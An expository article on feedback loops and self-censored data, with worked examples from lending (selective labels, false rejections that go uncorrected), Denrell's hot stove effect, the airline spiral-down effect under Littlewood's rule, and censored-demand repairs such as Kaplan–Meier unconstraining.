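# Self-censored data and downward spirals in systems that learn from their own decisions

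## How a system's decisions shape the data it learns from

Many organisations let a statistical model make routine decisions and then use the results to improve the model. An airline forecasts how many travellers will pay a high fare, holds back seats for them, and updates the forecast from its ticket sales. A lender predicts which applicants will repay, lends to those, and updates the prediction from their repayments. Police departments, online shops, news and video sites, and companies that train language models by trial and error all use versions of this cycle. In each case, the data result from the system's own decisions. The lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records lack those outcomes. Such records are *self-censored data*, in which some outcomes are missing or altered because of the system's own earlier decisions.

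Learning from experience works only if mistakes show up in the data. When data is self-censored, a mistaken forecast can lead to a decision that keeps the contrary evidence from being recorded, so the mistake may last indefinitely. Under some conditions, repeated updating even leads to worse decisions than no updating at all. Researchers have described versions of this problem as the "hot stove effect" in organisation studies, "spiral-down" in airline analysis, and the "bank loan problem" in machine learning.

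### The loop

The cycle begins when someone fits a model to past records. They use the model to make decisions and record the results. They then fit it again on data that includes those results, which is called *retraining*.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) describes the cycle in a form that suits lending. Each applicant has observable features *x*, such as a credit score, and an eventual outcome *y*, repayment or default. A fitted function turns *x* into a predicted chance of repayment, and the lender approves the loan if the prediction reaches a cutoff. The pair (*x*, *y*) later joins the training data, but only if the lender approved the loan. If every pair joined regardless of the decision, the decisions would not influence what the model learns. Because only approved loans are added, the lender's past decisions determine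 the data used to train the model that makes the next ones.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action or, for a language model, of each text it may write. The lender's policy gives approval a probability of one above the cutoff and zero below it. That zero causes much of the difficulty, because the lender will never get a repayment record for someone with no chance of approval, however many applications it receives.

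### What a decision can do to data

A decision can prevent an outcome from being observed. A lender that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Researchers call outcomes that are available only for cases that received a particular decision *selective labels*.

A system's decision can also change what a record means, which is harder to notice because no data is missing. Suppose a traveller would have paid the high fare but finds a cheap seat still on sale and buys that. The airline correctly records a low-fare sale, but an analyst who takes it as a sign of low-fare demand has misread it, because the airline's decision to keep cheap seats open produced the sale. Pagan and colleagues give a credit example in which a lender charges a risky-looking applicant a higher interest rate, and the higher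 rate makes default more likely. A default is then recorded as evidence about the borrower, although it partly reflects the rate. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe the same effect in policing, where extra patrols in a predicted hotspot raise the amount of crime that officers record there, even if the underlying amount has not changed. They point out that such a prediction produces no error signal. It came true, so there is no obvious reason for a person or a machine to check it again.

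Finally, a decision can change the population itself. Students from a group with low admission rates may stop applying to college, and readers may adopt the opinions that a news site keeps recommending to them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the word "performativity" for the general case of predictions influencing what they predict.

Real systems mix these effects. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five kinds of feedback and find that lending can have all five at once: a loan decision can affect the borrower's ability to repay, the credit score, the outcome of the loan, the data available for retraining, and who applies. A method that fills in missing repayment data therefore does nothing about defaults that the interest rate caused. Feedback can also correct errors. In one of their simulations, new observations of users' behaviour gradually removed a systematic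 underestimate of one group's interests.

### Ten trial loans

Hidden outcomes alone can do lasting damage, as a small example shows. A lender divides applicants into segments, say by occupation and region, and makes ten trial loans in each. It then approves a segment if at least 80% of the segment's loans so far have been repaid, and refuses it otherwise. It retrains by recomputing this percentage as new repayments come in.

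Take a segment whose members truly repay 90% of the time. The lender ought to approve it. But ten loans are a small sample, and the chance of seeing seven or fewer repayments is

1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) ≈ 0.07,

where the three numbers in brackets are the probabilities of ten, nine and eight repayments. So about 7% of such segments fall below the cutoff by bad luck. The lender refuses them, makes no more loans there, and therefore has no new repayments from which to recompute anything. Their average estimate is about 68%, more than twenty points too low, and it will still be 68% in ten years.

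A segment that truly repays only 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of showing eight or more repayments in ten, so mistakenly approving it is the more common of the two errors. But the lender can correct this error because it goes on lending to the segment and seeing the results. If the next hundred loans go as expected, sixty borrowers repay, the running share falls to about 62%, and the lender closes the segment after losing money for a while.

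After the trial, the lender keeps lending to the bad segments it wrongly accepted, and the results expose those errors. It gets no such evidence about the good segments it wrongly refused, because it has stopped lending to them. The imbalance grows slightly over time, because a good segment that passed the trial can still have a poor run later. If the lender reviews every segment again after twenty loans in total, about another 2% of the good ones drop below the cutoff, and none of those already refused come back.

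*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes this asymmetry for neural networks that decide on one applicant after another. False acceptances correct themselves as the true labels arrive, but false rejections can be self-fulfilling, because the cases that would correct the model never enter its training data. For a lender stuck in this way, regret (the total reward lost compared with the best possible decisions) grows without limit, because the lender loses more with each new creditworthy applicant it turns away.

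### The hot stove effect

The principle predates the machine-learning work. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that any process that repeats what has succeeded will be biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. They called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. They argued that ordinary learning from experience would lead even someone with no dislike of risk to avoid risk and resist change, behaviour that observers tend to attribute to temperament or culture. A risky option with a good average still produces more very bad results than a safe one, and a single very bad result can be enough to stop the learner from trying it again.

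*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that a learner can end up with biased beliefs even if it only cuts back on sampling after poor results, rather than stopping altogether. In the paper's worked example, a learner draws two payoffs from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the two payoffs average above zero, the learner draws ten more. If they average below zero, it draws only one more. It then takes the plain average of all the payoffs. Across many such learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% are below zero.

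The reason is a matter of weights. Suppose the first two draws average +1. Their sum is 2, and after ten more draws that sum is a small part of a total of twelve observations, so the expected final average is 2/12, or one sixth. Suppose instead that they average −1. Only one draw follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad luck were equally likely at the start, but the bad luck keeps four times as much of its influence. In general, if *u* is the true average, *k* the size of the first sample, *n* the size of the second and *x̄* the first average, the expected final estimate is

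*u* + Cov(*x̄*, *k*/(*k* + *n*)),

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. The fraction is the weight that the first sample keeps in the final average. When a better first impression leads to a larger second sample, that weight falls as *x̄* rises, so the covariance is negative and the estimate comes out too low. The learner has not misused any observation along the way. Averaging is unbiased when the sample size is fixed in advance, and it stops being so once the results determine how much more sampling there will be.

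Better statistics only partly remove this pessimism. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start from a prior belief about how good such sources usually are and revise it according to how informative the data are. Their beliefs are correct on average, because the pessimists have seen less data and so hold less extreme beliefs than the optimists. But most learners are still too pessimistic relative to the prior. With the same sampling plan, 53.4% of them finish below its average, and 57.7% do when the variance of the payoffs is five times as large.

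The strength of the effect depends on the learner's policy and on what the learner can observe. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, a modelling study of risky choice, finds that a simple learner becomes trapped in the safe option when it weights recent results more heavily, picks whatever currently looks best more strictly, or both. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* notes that feedback on the option not taken also matters. An investor who sells a share in a panic can still look up its price next month and regret the sale, but a lender can't look up whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

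### Why more data of the same kind does not help

In Denrell's model, the bias fades as the number of draws grows, but only because the learner always draws at least once more. The lender with the cutoff makes no further loans to a segment it has refused. It may process a million more applications and know the repayment rate of its approved segments to three decimal places, while its estimate for a refused segment still rests on the original ten loans.

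Checking the model against new data is no safeguard if the lender's own decisions filtered that data too. The lender's loans to good segments repay at about 90%, as expected, but that figure doesn't show whether the lender is refusing other good segments. Real lenders have an advantage over the lender in the example because they usually fit a single model across all applicants, so repayments in one segment inform the estimate for a similar one. This can lead the lender to approve a wrongly refused segment if the model is right about which segments are alike, but if the model is wrong, it will extend the error to applicants the lender has never tried.

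The lender needs different data, and to get it, it has to make some loans that it would reject based on its current estimates. This is called *exploration*, which means taking some actions for what they reveal, even though they don't look best now. If the lender made ten more loans in a good segment that had shown seven repayments out of ten, the segment would get back above the cutoff about 74% of the time. Even accidental exploration can be enough. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a model that received feedback only on the users it selected soon learned to predict one group well but kept mispredicting another. Its error on the second group eventually shrank because measurement noise occasionally pushed a member of that group over the cutoff.

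*Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that a lending platform approved every application for three weeks, without screening, to observe how all its applicants repaid. This was a large departure from normal practice, since the approval rate for first applications in the platform's data was about 37%.

Few lenders would do that lightly, because the same ten extra loans would bring four expected defaults in a segment that truly repays at 60%, and the lender cannot know beforehand which kind of segment it is testing. Denrell and March saw the same trade-off in organisations, where whatever protects a good option from early rejection also makes people more likely to persist with a bad one. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) reports the same pattern in lending algorithms that build optimism into the model, which make fewer false rejections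 but more false acceptances. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the cost of a default and how many future applicants would benefit from the correction.

### Stuck errors and downward spirals

The lender's estimate for the wrongly refused segment is a stuck error. It is costly but does not grow, because the lender loses the same business each year and retraining leaves the estimate unchanged. The form of the lender's model is correct, since each segment does have a fixed repayment rate, and the lender would find that rate if it kept lending to the segment.

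In a downward spiral, each round makes the next one worse because the new decision pushes the next batch of data further in the direction of the error. This can happen when people stop using the system. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech-recognition products that work less well for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers give up on the product, so the next training set contains fewer of their voices. The retrained model then recognizes their speech less accurately than before, and more of them leave.

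Another way is through a *misspecified model*, one whose assumed form cannot match the true process whatever its parameters. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) analyses an airline whose model treats demand for expensive tickets as a fixed quantity, though it depends on whether cheap tickets are on sale. The airline's initial decisions are somewhat wrong, and they can get worse as it refits the model to its own sales data, because each refit responds to a distortion that the previous one created.

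A rough way to separate the two cases is to imagine that the organisation stops retraining. The refused segment would be no better or worse off, whereas the airline's decline would halt. The cases are harder to tell apart from inside the organisation, because a stuck error looks like stability and a spiral can look like a shrinking market. Sales of expensive tickets really are falling. A spiral doesn't have to continue forever, though. In one of the simulations by Kleywegt and colleagues, the number of seats held back for high-fare customers eventually settled at the worst possible value.

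## The spiral-down effect in airline seat control

An airline that sells seats on a flight at two fares has to decide how many to keep for people who will pay the higher one. Holidaymakers tend to book early and look for low fares, while business travellers book late and pay more. If the airline sells every seat at the low fare in the first weeks, it has to turn late bookers away, and if it holds back too many seats, some fly empty. The number of seats it holds back for later high-fare buyers is called the *protection level*, and airlines reset it as new sales records come in.

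The *spiral-down effect* is the repeated decline in high-fare forecasts, protected seats and revenue that occurs when an airline misreads those records. Each step looks reasonable by itself, because the usual rule for choosing the protection level is correct under its own assumptions and the airline's forecasting method may also be sound.

### Littlewood's rule

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) traces the rule to 1972, when Ken Littlewood of the airline BOAC worked out how many discounted seats to offer given the demand expected later. The rule is based on a comparison made one seat at a time.

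Call the high fare *f*₁ and the low fare *f*₂, and let *D* be the number of high-fare customers who will eventually turn up. Suppose the airline has already protected some seats and is considering one more, which would be the ℓ-th. If it sells that seat now, it gets *f*₂ for certain. If it holds the seat back, it gets *f*₁, but only if at least ℓ high-fare customers come. Holding it back is therefore worthwhile as long as

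*f*₁ × P(*D* ≥ ℓ) > *f*₂.

The chance of needing the ℓ-th seat falls as ℓ grows, so at some point the inequality fails and the airline should stop. Write *H*(*x*) for the probability that *D* is at most *x*. The stopping point is then the smallest ℓ for which

*H*(ℓ) ≥ γ, where γ = 1 − *f*₂/*f*₁.

The airline should protect a number of seats equal to the γ-quantile of high-fare demand, which is the level that demand stays at or below with probability γ. With fares of 400 and 100, γ is 0.75, and the airline should hold back a seat if the chance of selling it at the high fare is more than 25%. With fares of 100 and 70, γ is only 0.3, and the chance must be more than 70%, because otherwise the expected revenue from holding the seat is no more than the certain 70 from selling it at the low fare.

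The derivation assumes that low-fare customers arrive first and that each customer wants only one kind of ticket. It also assumes that *H* describes the travelling public, that the airline can estimate *H* from past flights, and that the airline's choice of ℓ does not affect it.

### Buyers who would pay more

Airlines used to separate the two kinds of customer with ticket restrictions. Belobaba (2004), in *Research Highlights*, gives the example of American Airlines' fares between Boston and Seattle. In October 2001, a round trip cost between $458 and $1,001 for anyone who booked two or three weeks ahead and stayed over a Saturday night. A business traveller who wanted to be home by Friday had to pay at least $2,083. By May 2004, American and Alaska Airlines had replaced the Saturday rule on that route with a one-day minimum stay, and the same traveller could fly for $683 with a week's notice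 or $374 with three weeks'.

Once the restrictions are gone, some customers who would have paid the high fare buy cheap seats instead, which the industry calls *buy-down*. The airline then records fewer high-fare sales. If it uses those sales as its measure of high-fare demand, its next forecast is lower, and Littlewood's rule gives a lower protection level. The airline puts more cheap seats on sale for the next flight, more of these customers buy them, and recorded high-fare sales fall again.

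Eijken's (2009) master's thesis, *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, gives an example that can be worked by hand. A plane has 60 seats, and exactly 50 people want to take each flight. All of them would pay the high fare of 400 but will take the low fare of 100 if they can get it. The airline starts with the best possible protection level, 60, which leaves no low-fare seats. After each flight, it resets the level to the 0.75-quantile of all its high-fare sales so far.

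| Flights | Protection level | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Ten seats flew empty on the first flight, so the airline opens ten seats to low-fare buyers on the second. Ten of the same fifty customers buy them, and recorded high-fare sales fall to 40. By flight 257 the airline has lost 75% of its revenue, although its customers and their willingness to pay have not changed.

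Each stage lasts about four times as long as the one before. The 0.75-quantile drops to a new value only when three quarters of all the records are at or below that value, and the number of older, higher records grows with each stage. Keeping old records therefore slows the decline but does not stop it.

In this example, the protection level can stay the same or drop, but it cannot rise. High-fare sales begin only after the cheap seats have gone, so they all come from protected seats, and the record for a flight can never exceed that flight's protection level. Suppose the airline has set its level at *L*, the γ-quantile of its records. At least a share γ of those records are then at or below *L*. The next record will also be at or below *L*, so that share cannot fall, and the new quantile cannot be above *L*.

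This ratchet can occur without flexible buyers. Suppose the two groups are completely separate and the airline counts only tickets sold. If high-fare demand happens to be weak on the first flight, the airline protects few seats on the second. When those seats sell out, the airline records the same sales whether five more people wanted a ticket or fifty. The protection level is stuck below that first poor result, much as the lender in the earlier example was stuck with its ten trial loans. Airlines know about this problem and use corrections, called *unconstraining*, to estimate the demand that a sell-out cut off. Buy-down is harder to correct because no sale is missing from the records.

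### The general model

Kleywegt and colleagues built a framework that covers all these cases. They divide customers into three types: some buy only high-fare tickets, some buy only low-fare tickets, and flexible customers accept either but prefer the cheaper. The airline records some quantity *X* after each flight and calls it high-fare demand. Its distribution is *G*(ℓ, *x*), the probability that *X* is at most *x* when the protection level is ℓ.

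After each flight *k*, the airline computes a forecast *Ĥₖ* from its initial forecast and the records *X*₁, …, *Xₖ*. It sets the next protection level *Lₖ* to the γ-quantile of *Ĥₖ*. The next record, *Xₖ*₊₁, comes from the distribution *G*(*Lₖ*, ·). The airline believes that it is learning a single distribution *H*, but the distribution it draws from changes whenever it changes the protection level.

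The framework allows any forecasting method that would find the right distribution if the protection level stopped moving, so it does not require bad forecasting. If the level settles at some value ℓ*, the forecast approaches *G*(ℓ*, ·) and, leaving aside some technical conditions, ℓ* must be the γ-quantile of *G*(ℓ*, ·). This condition requires only that the airline's choice fit the records it produces. It does not involve revenue, so a terrible level can meet it. On the 60-seat flight, the airline ends up forecasting no high-fare sales and seeing none, so an audit that compares forecasts with sales would find nothing wrong. Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2012), in *Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty*, proved that in a wider class of problems, where the decision is a quantile of past records, the model can look consistent with the data in the limit while the decisions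 are arbitrarily bad.

Whether the level goes down depends on the fares, the customers and the forecasting method. The full paper, which Kleywegt and colleagues published in 2006, gives conditions for a fall, and Eijken restates several of them. In one case the records scatter around the current protection level in a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ. The airline averages its records and adds σ*z*, where *z* is the γ-quantile of the standard bell curve. The expected change in the level at flight *k* works out as

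σ*z*/*k*.

The steps get smaller, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the level keeps drifting in the direction given by the sign of *z*. If the low fare is more than half the high fare, γ is below one half, *z* is negative and the level falls indefinitely. If the low fare is less than half, the level rises indefinitely. At exactly half, the level settles on a random number that depends on chance results from the early flights.

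With an exponential distribution in place of the bell curve, the threshold moves from a half to 1/*e*, about 0.37. The expected level after flight *k* is the previous level multiplied by

(*k* − 1 + α)/*k*, where α = ln(*f*₁/*f*₂).

At a fare ratio of 0.7, α is about 0.36, so the tenth flight lowers the expected protection level by around 6% and the hundredth by around 0.6%. At a fare ratio of 0.45, which lies between the two thresholds, the level would rise in the bell-curve case and fall in the exponential one. Both cases are simplified and assume that average recorded demand equals the protection level, whatever that level is. The 2006 paper acknowledges that the bell curve is unrealistic for ticket demand, though many earlier studies had used it. An upward drift doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an airline that protects every seat turns away people who can only afford the low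 fare.

Repeated updating does reach the best protection level if low-fare and high-fare buyers really are separate, low-fare buyers come first, and the airline counts every high-fare customer, because *G* then does not depend on ℓ. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, van Ryzin and McGill proved that an airline can reach this level without a demand forecast, by adjusting its protection levels according to how often certain combinations of seats fill up. Their proof relies on the standard optimality conditions for seat protection. Flexible buyers can be harmless too. Eijken shows that if every customer is flexible and the airline counts even those who arrive after the last seat has gone, the result depends on how many people want to fly. With fewer customers than seats, the protection level falls to zero. With exactly as many, it stays where it started, and with more,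 it climbs until everyone pays the high fare. A wrong model of demand is therefore not enough to cause a spiral, and in pricing, some misspecified models still lead to the best price.

### A hundred seats

The 2004 conference version of the paper gives an example with random demand and a model that is only slightly wrong. A plane has 100 seats, with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who will buy only the low fare arrive first, then 50 who will buy either fare, then 50 who will buy only the high fare. The revenue manager believes there are two separate groups averaging 75 each.

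The manager's model gives a protection level of 70, the 0.3-quantile of a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of random arrivals) with mean 75. The best level is 95. Littlewood's rule would have given this level if the manager had used a mean of 100, because about 100 people will pay the high fare once the cheap seats have gone.

Given the arrival rates, if the airline protects 70 seats, early customers almost always fill the 30 cheap seats and later customers fill the rest, so expected revenue is 30 × 0.7 + 70 = 91. If it protects 95, the five cheap seats bring in 3.5 and the protected seats bring in about 93, because a few of them sometimes stay empty, for a total of about 96.5. So if the manager used the wrong model once and never changed the level again, the airline would lose a little under 6% of its potential revenue.

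The manager instead keeps updating the level from high-fare ticket sales. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated ten histories that began with all 100 seats protected, and the level sank towards zero, the worst possible value. At zero, the low fare stays open until the plane is full. About 96 seats sell at 0.7 and the remaining four or so at 1, for revenue of roughly 71. That is 26% below the best possible revenue and 22% below what the airline would have earned by leaving the original mistake alone.

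The manager updates the protection level by *stochastic approximation*, which shifts it a little after each flight instead of recomputing a quantile from the whole history. In the method's usual form, the level goes down when recorded high-fare sales are at or below it and up when they are above it. This flight has far more customers than seats, so high-fare sales nearly always equal the protection level exactly. Each such sell-out lowers the level another step, as if demand had been no higher than the level.

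The decline can be slow. In the 2006 version of the simulation, by Eijken's description, the level fell steadily for about 800 flights and flattened out after about 2,000. Kleywegt and colleagues use a Monday-morning flight from New York to Los Angeles as their example, and at one flight a week, 2,000 flights would take 38 years. No airline's fares, schedule and competitors would stay the same for that long. Other forecasting methods react much faster, however, so this one simulation is a poor guide to how quickly an actual airline could lose money.

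### When the airline counts everyone

The obvious diagnosis for the 100-seat flight is missing data. An average of 150 people want to fly, 50 of them fail to get a seat, and the manager never hears of them. Kleywegt and colleagues considered this possibility by constructing an example that gives the manager "the benefit of the doubt". Here the airline goes on observing customers after the last ticket has gone, and its record of high-fare demand is

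*X* = *D*ₐ + *D*ₐᵦ − *D*ₐᵦ(ℓ).

*D*ₐ is the number of high-fare-only customers, *D*ₐᵦ is the number of flexible customers, and *D*ₐᵦ(ℓ) is the number of flexible customers who arrive while the low fare is still open. The first two terms depend only on customer demand, but the last also depends on the protection level. *X* therefore depends on the protection level too, even though the airline has observed every customer.

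At the arrival rates of the 100-seat flight, protecting 70 seats closes the low fare before the flexible customers arrive, and the airline records about 100 high-fare customers. With 30 protected seats it records about 80, and with none, about 54, although the same 150 people come on average each time. An analyst with a complete list of these people and what they bought could still underestimate high-fare demand by almost half, because the list doesn't show what low-fare buyers would have done if the low fare had been closed.

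On this flight, a complete count would be enough to prevent the spiral. Starting from a level of 70, the manager would record an average of 100 high-fare customers, raise the level towards 95, and keep it there. This happens because total demand is high enough to ensure that the low fare closes, and flexible customers who find it closed are counted at their true willingness to pay.

Unconstraining does not help on the 60-seat flight. Fifty people want to fly, all fifty get a seat, and the airline records every one of them, so there are no missing customers to estimate. The level still falls to zero. Missing records can start a spiral or make one worse, as they do on the 100-seat flight, but they are not the whole cause.

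Eijken's simulations show the same effect with random demand. A plane has 100 seats, fares are again 1 and 0.7, and an average of 100 customers arrive in mixed order, half of them flexible. The airline observes all of them and starts from the best protection level, about 58. The level falls under all three forecasting methods he tried: the bell curve, the exponential, and the plain quantile of past records. With the bell curve, the airline loses 7% of its revenue within five flights, because each new record greatly changes an average over so short a history. When the low fare is much lower relative to the high one, the level rises under the first two methods, as the theory predicts, but keeps falling under the plain quantile.

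The loss is much smaller than the 75% in the hand-worked example, where every customer would have paid four times the low fare. How much an airline could lose depends heavily on the gap between its fares and on how many of its customers are flexible.

### Evidence from airlines

People in the industry noticed the effect before anyone proved theorems about it. Kleywegt and colleagues credit a simulation that Boyd, Kambour and Tama presented in New York in 2001, at the first conference of the revenue management section of INFORMS, the American society for operations research, and add that some practitioners already knew of the effect. Talluri and van Ryzin wrote in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior* (October 2001) that most revenue management methods either ignored buy-up and buy-down or handled them roughly.

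A forecasting assumption that had been roughly true became false as airlines matched low-cost competitors and dropped their fare restrictions. Belobaba warned in 2004 that unadjusted systems would consistently under-forecast high-fare demand and protect too few seats for it. He noted that such systems filled planes without maximising revenue, so a manager who watched only the share of seats sold might have been pleased with the results. He also reported that many airlines were overriding their systems by hand.

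Belobaba (2006), in *Pricing Challenges*, used a simulator to estimate the revenue loss. Two airlines competed on one route with six fares from $125 to $425, and both used EMSRb, a widely used extension of Littlewood's rule to more than two fares. He removed advance-purchase rules and other restrictions in various combinations. Revenue fell by 0.5% to 45%, and in one of the fare structures seat control earned only 0.1% more than selling seats first come, first served. The simulation combines the loss from bad forecasts with the loss from travellers who escape a restriction and pay less, which would occur even with perfect forecasts, so the 45% can't be attributed to the spiral alone. The 0.1% is more informative because it suggests that seat control had become almost useless.

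Partial fare restrictions seem to give a good deal of protection against spiral-down. In an earlier simulation that Belobaba reported in 2004, the airlines kept their advance-purchase rules but dropped the Saturday-night stay requirement from all but the cheapest fare and narrowed the range of fares. Total revenue fell by 15%, but the gain from seat control rose from 5% to over 8%. Belobaba said in 2006 that very few airlines had fully unrestricted fares, so the conditions for the most dramatic spirals were rare.

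Hortaçsu and colleagues obtained two years of internal data from a large US airline, covering nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes, along with the airline's forecasts and the code of its pricing system. They found that 91% of passengers bought the lowest fare available. The system did not account for passengers switching to another cabin, flight or airline, and its code had hardly changed in 25 years.

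They also found that the airline's analysts deliberately inflated its demand forecasts to raise prices that they thought the system was setting too low. Forecast demand was on average 15% above actual demand, with a gap of nearly 25% about three months before departure and 8% close to departure. Inflating forecasts works against a downward spiral. The analysts' constant intervention also differs from the theoretical models, in which forecasts and protection levels follow each other without anyone intervening.

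That evidence does not show a spiral happening. A passenger who buys the lowest fare might not have paid more, so the 91% is an upper limit on buy-down, not an estimate. The carrier also forecast demand at each price, which is a better model than a fixed total for each fare. And the analysts had other reasons to distrust low prices, since the system did not account for its own later price changes and the pricing department often offered fares that were too low by the airline's own demand estimates. Hortaçsu and colleagues cite the spiral-down theory as one explanation of how such systems can misprice, but they do not track a protection level as it falls over successive rounds of retraining. Kleywegt and colleagues, Eijken and Belobaba show declines only in calculations and simulations.

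Airlines took the risk seriously enough to pay for research on it. Lecture notes from MIT list several forecasting methods meant to reverse or prevent a spiral by estimating how many customers would pay more. A research group with funding from seven large international airlines developed or tested these methods.

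## Repairs to airline forecasting and the revenue they recover

Airlines can correct for missing customers more easily than for buy-down. Inventory researchers have studied missing customers for decades in a simpler business, a shop whose owner orders perishable stock before knowing the day's demand.

### A shop that records only sales

Suppose a newsagent loses *c*ₒ on each unsold paper and *c*ᵤ on each sale it misses. If the owner knew the distribution of daily demand, the best order would be its *q*-quantile, where

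*q* = *c*ᵤ/(*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ).

Researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*, and Littlewood's rule is a special case of it. A protected seat that goes unsold costs the airline the low fare, and a seat it failed to protect costs the difference between the fares, so *q* equals 1 − *f*₂/*f*₁.

The newsagent records sales, which equal demand only when the stock lasts. As with the airline's 60-seat plane, if the owner treats sales as demand and orders the *q*-quantile of past sales, the order falls after quiet days but can't rise after busy ones, because sales can't exceed the stock.

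Unconstraining repairs this, as ten days of records can show. The shop stocked 10 papers on six of the days. It sold 6 and 8 on two of those days and ran out on the other four. It stocked 20 on the remaining four days and sold 7, 9, 13 and 16. With *q* = 0.8, the *q*-quantile of these raw sales is 10, so the owner would order 10.

Yet demand reached at least 10 on six days out of ten. Only two of those days, with sales of 13 and 16, show how far above 10 it went. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which comes from the statistics of survival times, uses those two days to estimate demand on all six. It works upwards through the records, and at each day that did not sell out, it multiplies the estimated chance of higher demand by (*r* − 1)/*r*, where *r* is the number of days with records at least that high. A sold-out day counts towards *r* only up to its stock level. Here the estimator gives demands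 of 13 and 16 a probability of 30% each, and the best order rises to 16.

*Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator* (Huh, Levi and colleagues, 2011) proved that if a shop keeps using this estimator to set its orders, they converge to the best order when demand comes in whole units. Eren and Maglaras (2010) proved a similar result for an airline with two fares. Their method fits a new demand distribution to the sales records at each step, and the protection levels converge to the best one even though some records stop at a sell-out.

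### Ordering extra stock to learn

The estimator requires data from some days with high stock. If the newsagent had stocked 10 papers every day, the records would contain no information about demand for a thirteenth paper.

Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated how much a few days of maximum stock reduce worst-case regret, the largest expected extra cost that any demand distribution could cause. In one case, a shop has 100 days of records and has always stocked 70% of the highest possible demand. If it had stocked the maximum on one of those days, its worst-case regret would be about 20% lower. Five such days would cut it to a third, about the same as stocking 90% of the maximum every day. More days at the usual stock level stop helping after the first few dozen.

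Many tills record sales but not whether the shop ran out, which rules out the Kaplan–Meier method. Kumar and Mouchtaki found that extra data can harm a shop that treats sales as demand. A few full-stock days help at first, but ordinary days accumulate and outweigh them, and the worst-case regret ends up at the same level however many full-stock days there were (they tried up to ten). These results assume the least favourable pattern of demand, so a typical shop would do better.

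How often a shop should overstock to learn about demand depends on whether it records turning customers away. *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem* (Besbes and Muharremoglu, 2013) considers a shop whose best estimate of the right order is 15. When it sells all 15, the owner cannot tell whether a sixteenth customer came, and even an infinite number of such days would not show whether 16 is the better order. The shop therefore has to order more than its best estimate on some days, and the number of those days grows with the logarithm of the time it has been trading. If it records whether it turned anyone away, it needs almost no such days. The mail-order company L.L. Bean changed its computer system to record lost sales.

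Deliberate overstocking is also unnecessary when demand is nearly continuous, for instance when the shop sells thousands of units on a typical day. The shop can raise its order by a small step proportional to *c*ᵤ after a sell-out and lower it by a small step proportional to *c*ₒ when stock is left over. These steps cancel on average when the order equals the *q*-quantile of demand. The manager of the 100-seat flight instead lowered the protection level after every sell-out.

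Studies of Bayesian shopkeepers, who start with an assumed family of demand distributions, differ somewhat on how much exploration matters. *The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information* shows that the best policy is to stock more than today's profit alone would justify. But *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* (Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi, 2014) finds that a shopkeeper who considers only today's profit still learns the best order quantity in the long run. Assuming a family of distributions helps because ordinary sales then provide some information about demand above the stock level, though that information is only as reliable as the assumption.

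### Customers who switch fares

All these methods assume that the shop's order hides some demand without changing it. That assumption fails for an airline whose customers switch fares, which is why unconstraining did nothing for the 60-seat flight. Unconstraining can even count people twice. When the cheap fare closes, the software estimates how many more cheap tickets the airline would have sold if the fare had stayed open, and adds them to low-fare demand. But some of those customers bought the high fare instead, so they are already in the records as high-fare demand.

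*Modelling the Performance of Revenue Management Systems in Different Competitive Environments* (Dar, 2006) simulated airlines with simplified fares and found that traditional forecasts could be too low or too high. Systems that forecast demand for each flight separately underestimated demand for expensive tickets and sold too many cheap ones. Systems that forecast demand for passengers' whole journeys overestimated that demand and turned away too many low-fare customers.

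An early repair, which Belobaba proposed in the 1980s, leaves the forecast alone and changes the seat rule. Let *d* be the chance that a customer who is refused the low fare buys the high one, which researchers call *diversion* or *buy-up*. If the airline refuses a low-fare request, it gets *f*₁ at once with probability *d*. Otherwise it still has the seat, which it will later sell at *f*₁ with probability P(*D* ≥ ℓ). It should therefore accept the request only if

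*f*₂ ≥ *d* × *f*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *f*₁ × P(*D* ≥ ℓ).

With fares of 400 and 100 and a *d* of zero, an airline should protect a seat if the chance of selling it at the high fare is at least 25%. A *d* of 10% lowers that threshold to about 17%. If *d* is above 25%, the airline should never sell the low fare.

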